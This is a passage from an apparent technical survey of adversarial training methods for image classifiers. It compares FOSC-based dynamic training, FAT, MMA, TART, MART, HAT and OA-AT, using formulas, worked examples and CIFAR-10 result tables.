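| 2 | −0.010 | −4 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 3 | +0.005 | −8 | 16 | 0.08 |

The FOSC of this small example is 0.12. It falls to zero if every value reaches the end of its range in the direction of its gradient, or if the gradient itself is zero. A network that is almost certain of the right class has a tiny gradient, so FOSC can be near zero even when the attack is still weak.

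FOSC tracks attack strength fairly well. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, attacked the test images with PGD-10 and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as FOSC approached zero. They also trained networks with different PGD step sizes. Steps of ε/2 or ε/4 produced the most robust networks, and the FOSC values of their training attacks clustered closer to zero, although the loss distribution hardly differed between step sizes.

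FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so PGD converged best when the network was least trained. Wang and colleagues suspected that these early attacks were too strong and replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust, and over 35% of attacks late in training had FOSC below 0.1, compared with under 30% when PGD was used throughout. This result is better evidence that the early attacks were too strong than the low early FOSC values, which might partly reflect small gradients in a network that doesn't yet respond much to its input.

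### Tightening the attack over time

Dynamic adversarial training turns this into a schedule. At epoch t, PGD stops working on an image once its FOSC drops below

$$c_t=\max\!\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\;0\Big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues set c_max to 0.5 and T′ to 100, in a run of 120 epochs. The threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100, after which every attack uses all ten steps. The average FOSC of a batch of FGSM examples gives a reasonable c_max for a new dataset. (The inequality in the published pseudocode points the wrong way. Copied literally, it would continue only the attacks that have already converged.)

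They also prove that training converges, up to an error. If every attack reaches a FOSC of at most δ, the average squared gradient of the robust loss is bounded by a term that shrinks with the number of updates plus

$$\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

where L_θx again limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the input, and μ measures how strongly the loss curves downwards within the budget. More training can't remove the second term, but stronger attacks can, which supports a threshold of zero at the end. The proof assumes that the loss has a single, well-rounded peak within each image's budget. That is more plausible at 2/255 than at 16/255.

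On the 8-layer network, dynamic training raised clean accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2%. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 42.4% under PGD-20 and from 36.3% to 37.3% under the C&W attack, which raises a wrong class's score relative to the right one's instead of raising cross-entropy. Curriculum adversarial training, an earlier method that simply increases the number of PGD steps over time, matched the gain in clean accuracy (72.4%) but not the gain in robustness (40.1% and 35.8%). An easy start therefore seems to account for most of the extra clean accuracy, and controlling convergence for most of the extra robustness.

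When Wang and colleagues lowered the budget towards 2/255, the gains over standard training shrank, and on MNIST the gains were below one point. This fits the idea that training needs weak early attacks mainly when the budget is far above ε*, but they tested no budgets above 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Stopping soon after the attack succeeds

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) bases the strength of each attack on the network's prediction instead of the epoch. It is meant to prevent cross-over, in which PGD pushes an image among images of another class.

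On CIFAR-10 an attacked cat can't land on a real dog photograph, since the closest training images of different classes are 54 levels apart. Zhang and colleagues locate the mixing inside the network instead. They trained an 8-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of its seventh layer in two dimensions. The two classes formed separate clusters for unaltered images and overlapped heavily after PGD-20. When the attack stopped at the first wrong prediction, the classes stayed mostly apart, which makes them much easier for the last layer to separate.

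FAT replaces the usual attack with

$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x'),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L\big(f(x'),y\big)-\min_k L\big(f(x'),k\big)\ge\rho$$

The constraint requires the network to misclassify the image by a margin of at least ρ. With cross-entropy, a wrong class must be at least e^ρ times as probable as the right one, or about twice as probable when ρ = 0.7. Among images that meet the constraint, FAT picks the one with the *lowest* loss. If no image within the budget meets it, FAT uses the highest-loss attack as usual.

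FAT uses shallow attacks because robust error counts an image as misclassified as soon as any attack succeeds, no matter how confident the model is in the wrong answer. Pushing the image further increases the loss but not the error. However, an update that fixes the shallow attack may leave deeper ones working, and FAT has to find those in later epochs, once the boundary has moved away from the image.

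Solving for x̃ exactly would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues stop PGD early. Their PGD-K-τ algorithm takes at most K steps and allows τ extra steps after the network first misclassifies the image. For example, an attack on a cat photograph might use K = 10, τ = 1, a budget of 8 levels and steps of 0.8 levels. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Steps taken | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Extra steps left | Next action |
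|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 1 | Prediction is right, so take a step |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 1 | Prediction is right, so take a step |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 1 | Prediction is wrong, so spend the extra step |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0 | Prediction is wrong and no extra steps remain, so stop |

The network trains on the image from step five, with the label "cat". A colour value that started at 120 and rose at every step is now 124, whereas PGD-10 would have raised it to 128. The final loss is −log 0.33, or 1.11, and the margin is log(0.55/0.33), or about 0.5.

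Under the same rule, the attack runs for all ten steps if the network never misclassifies the image. If the network already misclassifies the unaltered photograph, the attack takes one step and stops. With τ = 0, it takes no steps and the network trains on the photograph as it is. If an extra step restores the right answer, the attack continues until the network is wrong again. With τ = K, the algorithm is ordinary PGD.

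Zhang and colleagues varied τ on two networks. Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ grew, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off at around τ = 2, so they recommend trying values from 0 to 3. FAT also uses less compute, since many attacks end early. As the network becomes more robust during training, it takes more steps to fool, so the attacks get stronger without a schedule and the compute savings shrink.

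*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) had earlier applied much the same idea to a different kind of attack, limited by how much brightness it moves between pixels and how far. During training, the method let the attack budget grow within a range and used the first adversarial example it found.

### FAT at larger training budgets

A larger training budget does less damage when most attacks stop well short of it. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 0.03 to 0.15 (about 8/255 to 38/255) and tested them at 8/255 and 16/255. With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy rose slightly, then fell sharply once the training budget passed 0.06 (about 15/255). FAT stayed robust at much larger budgets, although with τ = 3 its robust accuracy also declined above 0.09. On SVHN, standard adversarial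 training failed above 0.03.

FAT also has a limit. Above a training budget of about 0.075, both kinds of network did badly under C&W, even where FAT still did well under PGD. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training and test attacks. Whatever the cause, PGD accuracy alone would overstate how large a budget FAT can handle.

They then trained a wide network, WideResNet-32-10. The figures below are accuracies at a test budget of 8/255. Those for the other three methods come from Wang and colleagues.

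| Method | Training budget | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Curriculum | 8/255 | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Dynamic | 8/255 | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

At the same training budget, FAT improved clean accuracy by two points over standard training but barely improved robustness. Doubling FAT's training budget erased the gain in clean accuracy but raised accuracy by four points under PGD-20 and two under C&W. Dynamic training lowered the wide network's clean accuracy by two points, although it had raised the small network's by six.

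FAT made less difference when combined with TRADES. On the slightly deeper WideResNet-34-10, TRADES with β = 6 had 84.9% clean accuracy and 54.5% accuracy against the C&W attack. The FAT version had 86.6% and 54.3% at a training budget of 8/255, and 84.4% and 54.4% at 16/255.

These differences are small compared with the effect of choosing a good checkpoint, which brought standard adversarial training to 56.8% in Rice and colleagues' run. The comparison isn't exact because their attack had fewer steps, but a fair test of dynamic training or FAT needs a baseline with the same stopping rule.

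### Setting each budget at the decision boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, work with each image's margin, the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the current network misclassify it. They show that the effect of an ordinary adversarial update depends on whether ε is above or below this margin:

- If ε equals the margin, lowering the loss under attack increases the margin.
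- If ε is smaller, it increases a lower bound on the margin.
- If ε is larger, it increases only an upper bound, and the margin itself may shrink.

Suppose an image has a margin of 3 levels and the budget is 8. Training can lower the loss at a distance of 8 levels while the boundary stays at 3, or even moves closer. With a large budget and a young network, most images are in this position. (The theorem uses a loss based on the gap between class scores. For cross-entropy, the result for small ε holds approximately.)

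An experiment with L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 supports this. Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 training images. After training at a fixed budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images still had a margin below 0.05, while others had margins well above 2.5. With MMA training, 20.4% had a margin below 0.05.

Max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, sets ε for each image to its current margin. For each batch, it does the following:

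1. It separates the images that the network gets wrong and trains on them unaltered.
2. It attacks each remaining image with PGD, using the margin stored from the last time as the budget.
3. It searches along the direction of that attack for the point where the prediction changes, and stores the distance as the new margin.
4. If the margin is below a cap, d_max, it trains on the image at that point. Images beyond the cap get no attack.

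The correctly classified images also contribute their clean loss, with half the weight of the attacked loss. Without this term, the loss became so flat around each image that it was hard to find the boundary with PGD.

The table compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 under L∞. Ding and colleagues counted an image as robust only if it survived ten PGD attacks on the network itself and 310 attacks transferred from other networks.

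| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| PGD at 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

PGD training at 24/255 collapsed to something close to a constant classifier, while MMA with a cap of 32/255 trained normally. MMA avoided the collapse by not training for robustness that the network couldn't achieve, which makes it attractive when the right budget is unknown. But the network trained with that cap withstood attacks of size 32/255 on only 0.8% of images, so the cap isn't a budget in the usual sense. For robustness at 16/255, PGD training at that budget works better than MMA but loses 15 points of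 clean accuracy. At 8/255, TRADES beats MMA by almost six points with about the same clean accuracy.

### Other rules for each image

Instance-adaptive training reaches a similar result without searching for the boundary. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman introduced it in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), arguing that on CIFAR-10 a budget of 8/255 is too large for some images and needlessly small for others. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) gives a simple version of the rule. Each image has its own ε, which rises by a constant factor after an epoch in which the attack fails and falls by a constant factor after one in which it succeeds. With a factor of 1.1, an ε of 8/255 would become 8.8/255 or 7.3/255.

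The images that ended up with small budgets were often ambiguous, with similar images in another class, and a smaller budget makes sense for those. But the rule can't distinguish them from clear images that the network hasn't learned yet. It reduces the budget for those too, so they get less of the training they need.

*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses a fixed formula instead of a search, giving larger budgets to images that are already robust without extra computation. Unlike MMA and instance-adaptive training, this method pushes those images well past the decision boundary by design.

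A recent method sets each attack's strength by the attack's direction instead of its success. In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2026) start from the idea that real images lie on a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Part of each perturbation runs along this surface and part points away from it. They argue that the part pointing away distorts the decision boundary where no real images occur, which lowers clean accuracy without any benefit.

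The TART method estimates the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a short list of numbers and reconstructs them. Small changes to those numbers show which directions run along the surface near a given image. In training, TART attacks every image in the batch at 8/255 and measures how far each attack moves its image along the surface. It keeps the attacks on the half of the batch that moved farthest and uses the unaltered images for the other half, so each image has a budget of either 8/255 or zero. Training takes 1.24 times as long as with the standard method.

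The best support for choosing by direction comes from artificial data on a hemisphere, where Yi and colleagues knew the surface exactly. They attacked the quarter of points whose perturbations had the largest component along the surface and left the quarter with the smallest unaltered, then swapped the two groups. The first arrangement had higher clean and robust accuracy in every setting. With 100 dimensions, four classes and a budget of 0.05, its clean accuracy was 93.5% and its robust accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 87.9% and 43.9% after the swap.

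Their theoretical argument is weaker. It bounds the difference between the error on clean data and the error on the training attacks by four times the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is 1 whenever the distributions don't overlap, whether the attacked images lie just off the surface or far from it. The bound is then 4, which is uninformative because error rates can't differ by more than 1.

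On CIFAR-10, TART raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-32-10 from 81.5% to 83.5% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.9% to 36.6%. Adding TART to TRADES, MART and one other method raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.2%, but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 25.3% to 25.1%.

These baselines are low, however. TART computes the surface around each training image in advance, so it can't use the usual random crops and flips, and Yi and colleagues left them out for every method. Their standard network correctly classified 37.1% of test images under PGD-20, compared with 45.8% for the wide network of Mądry and colleagues. Leaving half of each batch unaltered may help most when a network is badly overfitted, so the gains could be smaller in an ordinary training run.

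### The cost in robust accuracy

All these methods make the attacked images easier to fit, most of them by leaving out the strongest attacks. Dynamic training is the exception because it finishes at full strength. FAT uses a full ten-step attack only on images that the network classifies correctly until almost the end of the attack, and MMA never trains on images attacked past the decision boundary. A network could therefore learn to resist the attacks used in training and still fail against stronger ones within the same budget.

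Stronger tests show that this happens to some extent. In the GAMA tests of Addepalli and colleagues, FAT was less robust than PGD training by 0.6 points at 8/255 and 3.8 points at 16/255, but its gains in accuracy on clean images were larger than these losses. Both the loss in robustness from weaker attacks and the gain in clean accuracy grow with the budget.

*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* reports that MMA failed to improve on standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. Ding and colleagues had tested MMA carefully by the standards of the time, including with a gradient-free attack on the first 100 test images, but almost all their attacks were versions of PGD. MMA also flattens the loss around each image, as they noticed, and this can make PGD tests overestimate robustness.

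TART is the only one of these methods with AutoAttack results in its main comparison, and they show almost no loss of robustness. It is also the only one that keeps half of its attacks at full strength throughout training.

If training with weaker attacks reduces robustness, training with slightly stronger ones should increase it. Gowal, Qin and colleagues tested this in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), training at up to 1.2 times the test budget. Standard adversarial training at 8.8/255 reached 82.1% accuracy on clean images and 51.7% on images attacked at 8/255. With extra unlabelled training images, the figures were 90.2% and 58.7%. They describe the gain in robustness as marginal, but enough for standard adversarial training to match TRADES.

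Small changes in attack strength mostly trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy, much as β does in TRADES. At 8/255, FAT gains more clean accuracy than it loses in robust accuracy. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often the system will face an attack.

Weaker training attacks also make the training loss misleading. An attack that stops just past the boundary produces a much lower loss than a full-strength one, so a FAT run can appear to fit its training data well, and an ε* computed from its training loss would come out too high. Comparing FAT or MMA with standard training requires attacking the training images again with full-strength PGD and using that loss.

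For a network that trains stably at 8/255 but has poor clean accuracy, FAT with τ = 1 or 2 is a quick first experiment. At 16/255, FAT loses enough robustness to matter, so it makes sense to run PGD training alongside it. If full-strength attacks stall training only in the early epochs, dynamic training is safer because its final epochs include the attacks the network will have to withstand.

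## Changing the loss and the labels

FAT and MMA raise clean accuracy by weakening some of the attacks. Other methods keep the attacks at full strength and change the loss or the labels. Standard adversarial training gives every attacked image its original label and the same weight in the loss. MART departs from this because the network misclassifies some hard images even without an attack. HAT addresses excess margin, where the network resists much larger changes than the budget requires and takes space from neighbouring classes. OA-AT is for budgets so large that an attacked image may no longer match its label.

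### MART and the images the network gets wrong

By the usual definition, an adversarial example starts from an image that the network classifies correctly. But during training the network misclassifies many unaltered images, and PGD perturbs those too. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested whether these images matter as much as correctly classified ones.

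They trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10 at 8/255. It misclassified 13% of the unaltered training images. For comparison, they picked an equally large group of correctly classified images. They then retrained the network several times, each time treating one of the two groups differently and attacking all other images with PGD-10 as before. The table shows how robust accuracy under PGD-20 changed.

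| Treatment of one group | Applied to the misclassified 13% | Applied to as many correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Drops sharply | Drops slightly |
| FGSM instead of PGD-10 | Hardly changes | Tends to drop |
| Extra KL penalty in the loss | Rises clearly | Rises less |

The hard images therefore need some attack, but a crude one will do, and the choice of loss matters more.

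This seems to contradict FAT, which gives misclassified images a very weak attack or none. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes MART as focusing on the examples that FAT tries to avoid. The conflict may be milder than it looks, because the 13% of images in the experiment were fixed in advance and never attacked, even after the retrained network had learned to classify them. FAT and MMA attack an image more strongly once the network classifies it correctly. In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, MMA was about as robust as standard adversarial training under PGD-20 (48.3% against 47.6%).

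MART (misclassification aware adversarial training) builds on the last row of the table. Its loss for an image x with label y is

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

where x′ is the image after an ordinary PGD attack and p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the right class on the unaltered image. BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy here, not the binary cross-entropy that software libraries usually abbreviate this way:

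$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big)=-\log p_y(x')-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big)$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy. The second grows when a single wrong class has a high probability. Suppose the network assigns an attacked cat photograph a 33% probability of being a cat and 55% of being a dog. The cross-entropy is 1.11 and the second part is −log 0.45, or 0.80, for a total of 1.91. If the probability of cat were still 33% but no other class had more than 10%, the second part would be at most 0.11 and the total about 1.21. Ordinary cross-entropy is 1.11 in both cases, although a wrong class is more probable than cat only in the first.

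As in TRADES, the KL term penalises the network for changing its prediction under attack, but MART weights the penalty for each image by λ(1 − p_y(x)), where p_y(x) is the network's confidence in the correct label on the clean image. With λ = 5, the value in the main experiments, the weight is 0.5 at a clean confidence of 0.9 and 3.5 at 0.3. The factor is smooth because an on/off switch for misclassified images, though closer to the experiment, would have no useful gradient. With the smooth factor, training can also lower the loss by making the network more confident in the correct label on the clean image. The loss has no separate clean term, so this factor is the only place where MART compares a clean prediction with its label.

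However, the KL term has the greatest weight on images that the network gets wrong, where it pulls the attacked prediction towards a wrong clean prediction. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) describes the general problem that misclassified clean images can undermine this kind of alignment. Wang and colleagues reason that if the network can't fit the label without an attack, fitting it under attack may be too hard, and a stable prediction is a more realistic first goal. The boosted cross-entropy still pulls the prediction towards the right label.

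In their ablations on a ResNet-18, dropping the KL term, the factor or both lowered robust accuracy considerably. The factor helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly reduced overfitting after epoch 80. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with the ordinary kind also lowered robustness, and applying it to unaltered images caused severe overfitting late in training. Results stayed fairly stable for λ between 0.5 and 50.

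### MART under AutoAttack

The original scores were impressive. Zhou and Pei (2025) later compared the same losses, with AutoAttack included, in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*. All figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Comparison | Method | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Standard | 84.44% | 47.55% | 45.98% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | TRADES | 82.90% | 50.25% | 48.29% | – |
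| Wang and colleagues | MART | 83.07% | 55.57% | 54.87% | – |
| Zhou and Pei | Standard | 83.92% | 51.71% | 51.18% | 43.77% |
| Zhou and Pei | TRADES | 82.40% | 53.84% | 51.47% | 48.72% |
| Zhou and Pei | MART | 83.12% | 55.43% | 51.45% | 48.13% |

In the original comparison, MART led TRADES by more than five points under PGD and more than six under C&W. In the later comparison, it led by 1.6 points under PGD, tied under C&W and trailed by 0.6 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, MART led TRADES by 0.3 points under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was 4.6 points lower. Wang and colleagues had checked for misleading gradients by running SPSA, a gradient-free attack, which did no better than PGD. Still, MART scored seven points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while TRADES scored five points lower.

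MART's 4.4-point lead over standard training under AutoAttack may also be inflated, because the standard network scores unusually low. Addepalli and colleagues got 48.6% under AutoAttack from a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training, slightly more than MART has here. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) note in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that most proposed improvements were less effective on recent benchmarks than stopping training early.

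MART seems to overfit less. Wang and colleagues compared the best and last checkpoints of a WideResNet-34-10. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.7% to 49.3% for standard training and from 56.4% to 53.2% for TRADES, but only from 58.6% to 57.4% for MART. This smaller drop matters less to someone who already keeps the best checkpoint.

None of this shows how MART behaves at budgets above 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A larger budget lowers clean confidence, so the KL penalty would count heavily for more images, including some ambiguous images whose attacked versions really look like another class. MART can't distinguish these from clear images that the network hasn't learned yet. Its ε* is 0.8/255, compared with 0.5/255 for the standard loss, which gives little reason to expect it to help much at 16/255.

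### HAT and needless margin

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) examined how the decision boundary moves during adversarial training. They found that the margin grows more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and that this lowers clean accuracy.

If inputs lie on a line, with class A at 0, class B at 20 and a budget of 8, the boundary has to be at least 8 from each class, so any position from 8 to 12 works. If training pushes the boundary to 17, the input at 0 resists attacks up to 17, more than the 8 required, but an attack slightly larger than 3 fools the network on the input at 20. A new member of class B at 16.5 is misclassified as A even without an attack.

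In photographs, the decision boundary can move too far in some directions and not far enough in others. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a similar problem, calling the boundaries over-inclusive and linking them to heavy cross-over between natural and attacked images.

Helper-based adversarial training, or HAT, marks a point at which the network should stop defending the original class. As Zhou and Pei summarise the method, each training image x appears in three versions:

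1. The unaltered image x keeps its label y.
2. The attacked image x′ should get the same prediction as x.
3. The helper x″ doubles the attack, so x″ = x + 2(x′ − x). Its label ỹ is the wrong class that the attack reaches most easily, and a network from clean training supplies it.

If the attack raises a colour value from 120 to 128, the helper has 136. The loss in outline is

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),p(x')\big)+\gamma\,L\big(f(x''),\tilde y\big)$$

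The first two terms are the TRADES loss, and γ sets the weight of the helpers. In the example on the line, the helper for the input at 0 is at 16 and has label B, so a boundary at 17 now raises the loss. Helpers add little computation because they reuse the existing attack and the clean network trains quickly.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT clearly improves clean accuracy without making the network less robust. Zhou and Pei found a benefit too, but it took a different form on each dataset:

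| Dataset | Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 82.40% | 48.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | HAT | 82.54% | 50.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 55.23% | 23.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | HAT | 59.19% | 23.42% |

On CIFAR-10, HAT gained robustness at the same clean accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 it gained four points of clean accuracy but lost half a point of robustness. The balance between clean accuracy and robustness depends partly on β and γ, so these results don't contradict the original one.

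FAT also avoids pushing the decision boundary further than necessary, by stopping the attack just past the boundary. HAT keeps the full attack and uses the loss to limit how far the boundary moves, so it should be the safer choice if the model must be robust at exactly ε.

A helper's label is often wrong by human standards. With a budget of 8/255, the helpers are perturbed by 16/255, and many photographs attacked at that size still look like the original class. HAT trains the network to assign those images to another class, which is harmless if 8/255 is the limit. Someone who needs robustness at 16/255 has to set HAT's budget to 16/255, which moves the helpers to 32/255. Addepalli and colleagues found that changes of that size often make an image look like another class, so the helper labels would be more accurate. But HAT would still train the network to keep its original predictions on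 images attacked at 16/255, including images that no longer look like the original class.

Helper examples may also work with other defences. Hameed and Buesser (2022) observe in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* that common cures for robust overfitting, such as early stopping and weight perturbation, reduce clean accuracy further. They report that adding helper examples to these methods raises clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy, and that making the examples during the attack takes almost no extra computation.

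### OA-AT and attacks that change the label

Addepalli and colleagues designed oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT) for 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The "oracle" is a human viewer. They assume that no attack at 8/255 changes what a person sees, so the network should resist every attack. They don't consider robustness useful at 32/255, because so many attacks of that size change what a person sees. In between, the network should resist an attack that leaves the image recognisable and change its prediction when the image now shows something else.

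(The assumption about 8/255 is a little generous, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that people misread some attacked images even at that budget.)

Nobody can label millions of attacked images during training, so OA-AT makes two kinds of attack that should be label-changing or label-preserving by construction.

Ordinary PGD on the network being trained produces the label-changing examples. When a network is robust, attacked images tend to look like the class the attack moves them towards, because the network has learned to ignore faint noise. The network's prediction on a strongly attacked image is then used in place of the human label.

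Label-preserving examples are harder to make. Square and another gradient-free attack, RayS, produce them well, but they need 5,000 to 10,000 queries per image. OA-AT instead runs PGD on

$$L\big(f(x'),y\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, measures how differently the inner layers of a network respond to two images. It agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. The attack has to raise the classification loss while keeping the LPIPS distance small, so it can't just replace a frog with a deer.

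How well LPIPS works depends heavily on the network used to compute it. The usual choice, AlexNet, failed to separate label-changing attacks from label-preserving ones, while an adversarially trained network separated them well. OA-AT computes LPIPS with a running average of the training network's weights, so it needs no extra model.

Addepalli and colleagues prove that there is always a λ that makes the attack label-preserving, but this λ could be so large that the attack hardly changes the image. In practice, they look for the smallest value that works. They settled on λ = 1 because larger values made the attack too weak to fool the network.

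### The mixed target

For a label-changing example, OA-AT no longer insists on the clean prediction. It trains with the loss

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(\tilde x)\,\Big\|\,\alpha\,p(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p(\hat x)\Big)$$

Here x̂ is the image after an attack at a reference budget at least as large as the final one, and x̃ is the same attack cut back to the current budget. Suppose the network gives an unaltered frog photograph a probability of 0.90 for frog and 0.02 for deer, and the strongly attacked version 0.30 for frog and 0.60 for deer. With α = 0.8, the target is

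- 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78 for frog, and
- 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.136 for deer.

The network should still classify the attacked image as a frog, but less confidently. OA-AT reduces the conflict between image and label but doesn't remove it. In this example, frog is still the most likely class even for an image that every viewer would call a deer.

For label-preserving examples, the target is the prediction on the clean image. For both kinds of example, the loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus β times the KL penalty, as in TRADES. OA-AT also perturbs the model's weights before each update, as AWP does.

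The two kinds of example appear only in the last quarter of training, when the rising budget passes 12/255. This is the schedule for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 over 110 epochs:

| Epochs | Budget | Attack steps | Training examples | α | LPIPS weight | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–27 | 4/255 | 5 | Ordinary attacks | – | – | 1.5 |
| 28–82 | 4/255 to 12/255 | 10 | Ordinary attacks | – | – | 1.5 |
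| 83–110 | 12/255 to 16/255 | 10 | The two kinds in alternate batches | 1 to 0.8 | 0 to 1 | 1.5 to 3 |

Starting late makes sense because the method relies on the network's own judgement of attacked images, which is poor at first. (The main text of the OA-AT paper has α increasing over training, while its supplement has it falling from 1 to 0.8. Falling is the sensible direction, because α = 1 is ordinary training and label conflicts get worse as the budget rises.)

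### What OA-AT gains at 16/255

The baselines are AWP with and without the warm start of Shaeiri and colleagues. Addepalli and colleagues again tuned the ResNet-18 networks to a clean accuracy of about 80%, and they tried several training budgets for each baseline.

| Network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square and RayS at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% | 27.20% |
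| ResNet-18 | AWP with warm start | 80.18% | 49.69% | 20.04% | 27.04% |
| ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 80.24% | 50.88% | 22.73% | 29.56% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 23.74% | 30.87% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | OA-AT | 85.32% | 58.04% | 26.93% | 35.31% |

OA-AT gains about three points under GAMA at 16/255 on both networks, with almost no change in clean accuracy. It also gains one to two points at 8/255, which is unusual for a method that trains at twice that budget. Against Square and RayS, which mostly leave the label intact, it gains 2.4 points on the small network and 4.4 on the large one. Training the ResNet-18 takes 7 hours 16 minutes, compared with 7 hours 27 minutes for AWP.

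The wide network was also more robust to L2 attacks of size 1 (34.5% compared with 28.9%) and to L1 attacks, though it had trained on neither. On SVHN, Addepalli and colleagues used smaller budgets because smaller perturbations can change the low-contrast digits. Clean accuracy there rose from 91.9% to 94.6%, and accuracy under GAMA at 12/255 rose from 30.7% to 34.3%.

On a ResNet-18, PGD training at 16/255 reached 26.7% accuracy under GAMA at that budget, four points more than OA-AT, but its clean accuracy was only 64.9% and it was less robust at 8/255. OA-AT is therefore the better choice for a system that has to work well on ordinary images, and PGD training may be better for one that faces attacks most of the time. PGD training leads by only one point under the Square attack, so much of its advantage under GAMA could come from attacks that change the image's true label, and resisting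 those isn't clearly desirable.

To test that idea further, Addepalli and colleagues sorted the test images by contrast, expecting low-contrast images to be easier to turn into another class. OA-AT's lead over AWP grew with contrast, which suggests that OA-AT gains most where attacks leave the picture recognisable. They didn't measure whether the network's predictions match people's once an attack has changed the picture, although such agreement was one of their stated goals. A test with human labels for the attacked images, like that of Tramèr and colleagues, would show whether they match.

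### What each part of OA-AT trades away

The ablation on ResNet-18 removes the parts one after another.

| Version | Clean | GAMA at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |
| Without the LPIPS term | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% | 31.37% |
| Without the mixed target (α = 1) | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% | 31.23% |
| Without either | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
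| Without either, constant budget of 16/255 | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |

Together, the LPIPS term and the mixed target add 3.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points at 8/255, but they lower accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 by 2.2 points. Some of that drop is intentional, because the network's prediction should change when an attack changes the true label. But accuracy under Square also falls by 0.9 points, and label changes are a poor explanation for that. The trade-off is better on WideResNet-34-10, where the LPIPS term adds 1.9 points of clean accuracy, lowers accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 by only 0.3 points, and slightly raises accuracy under Square.

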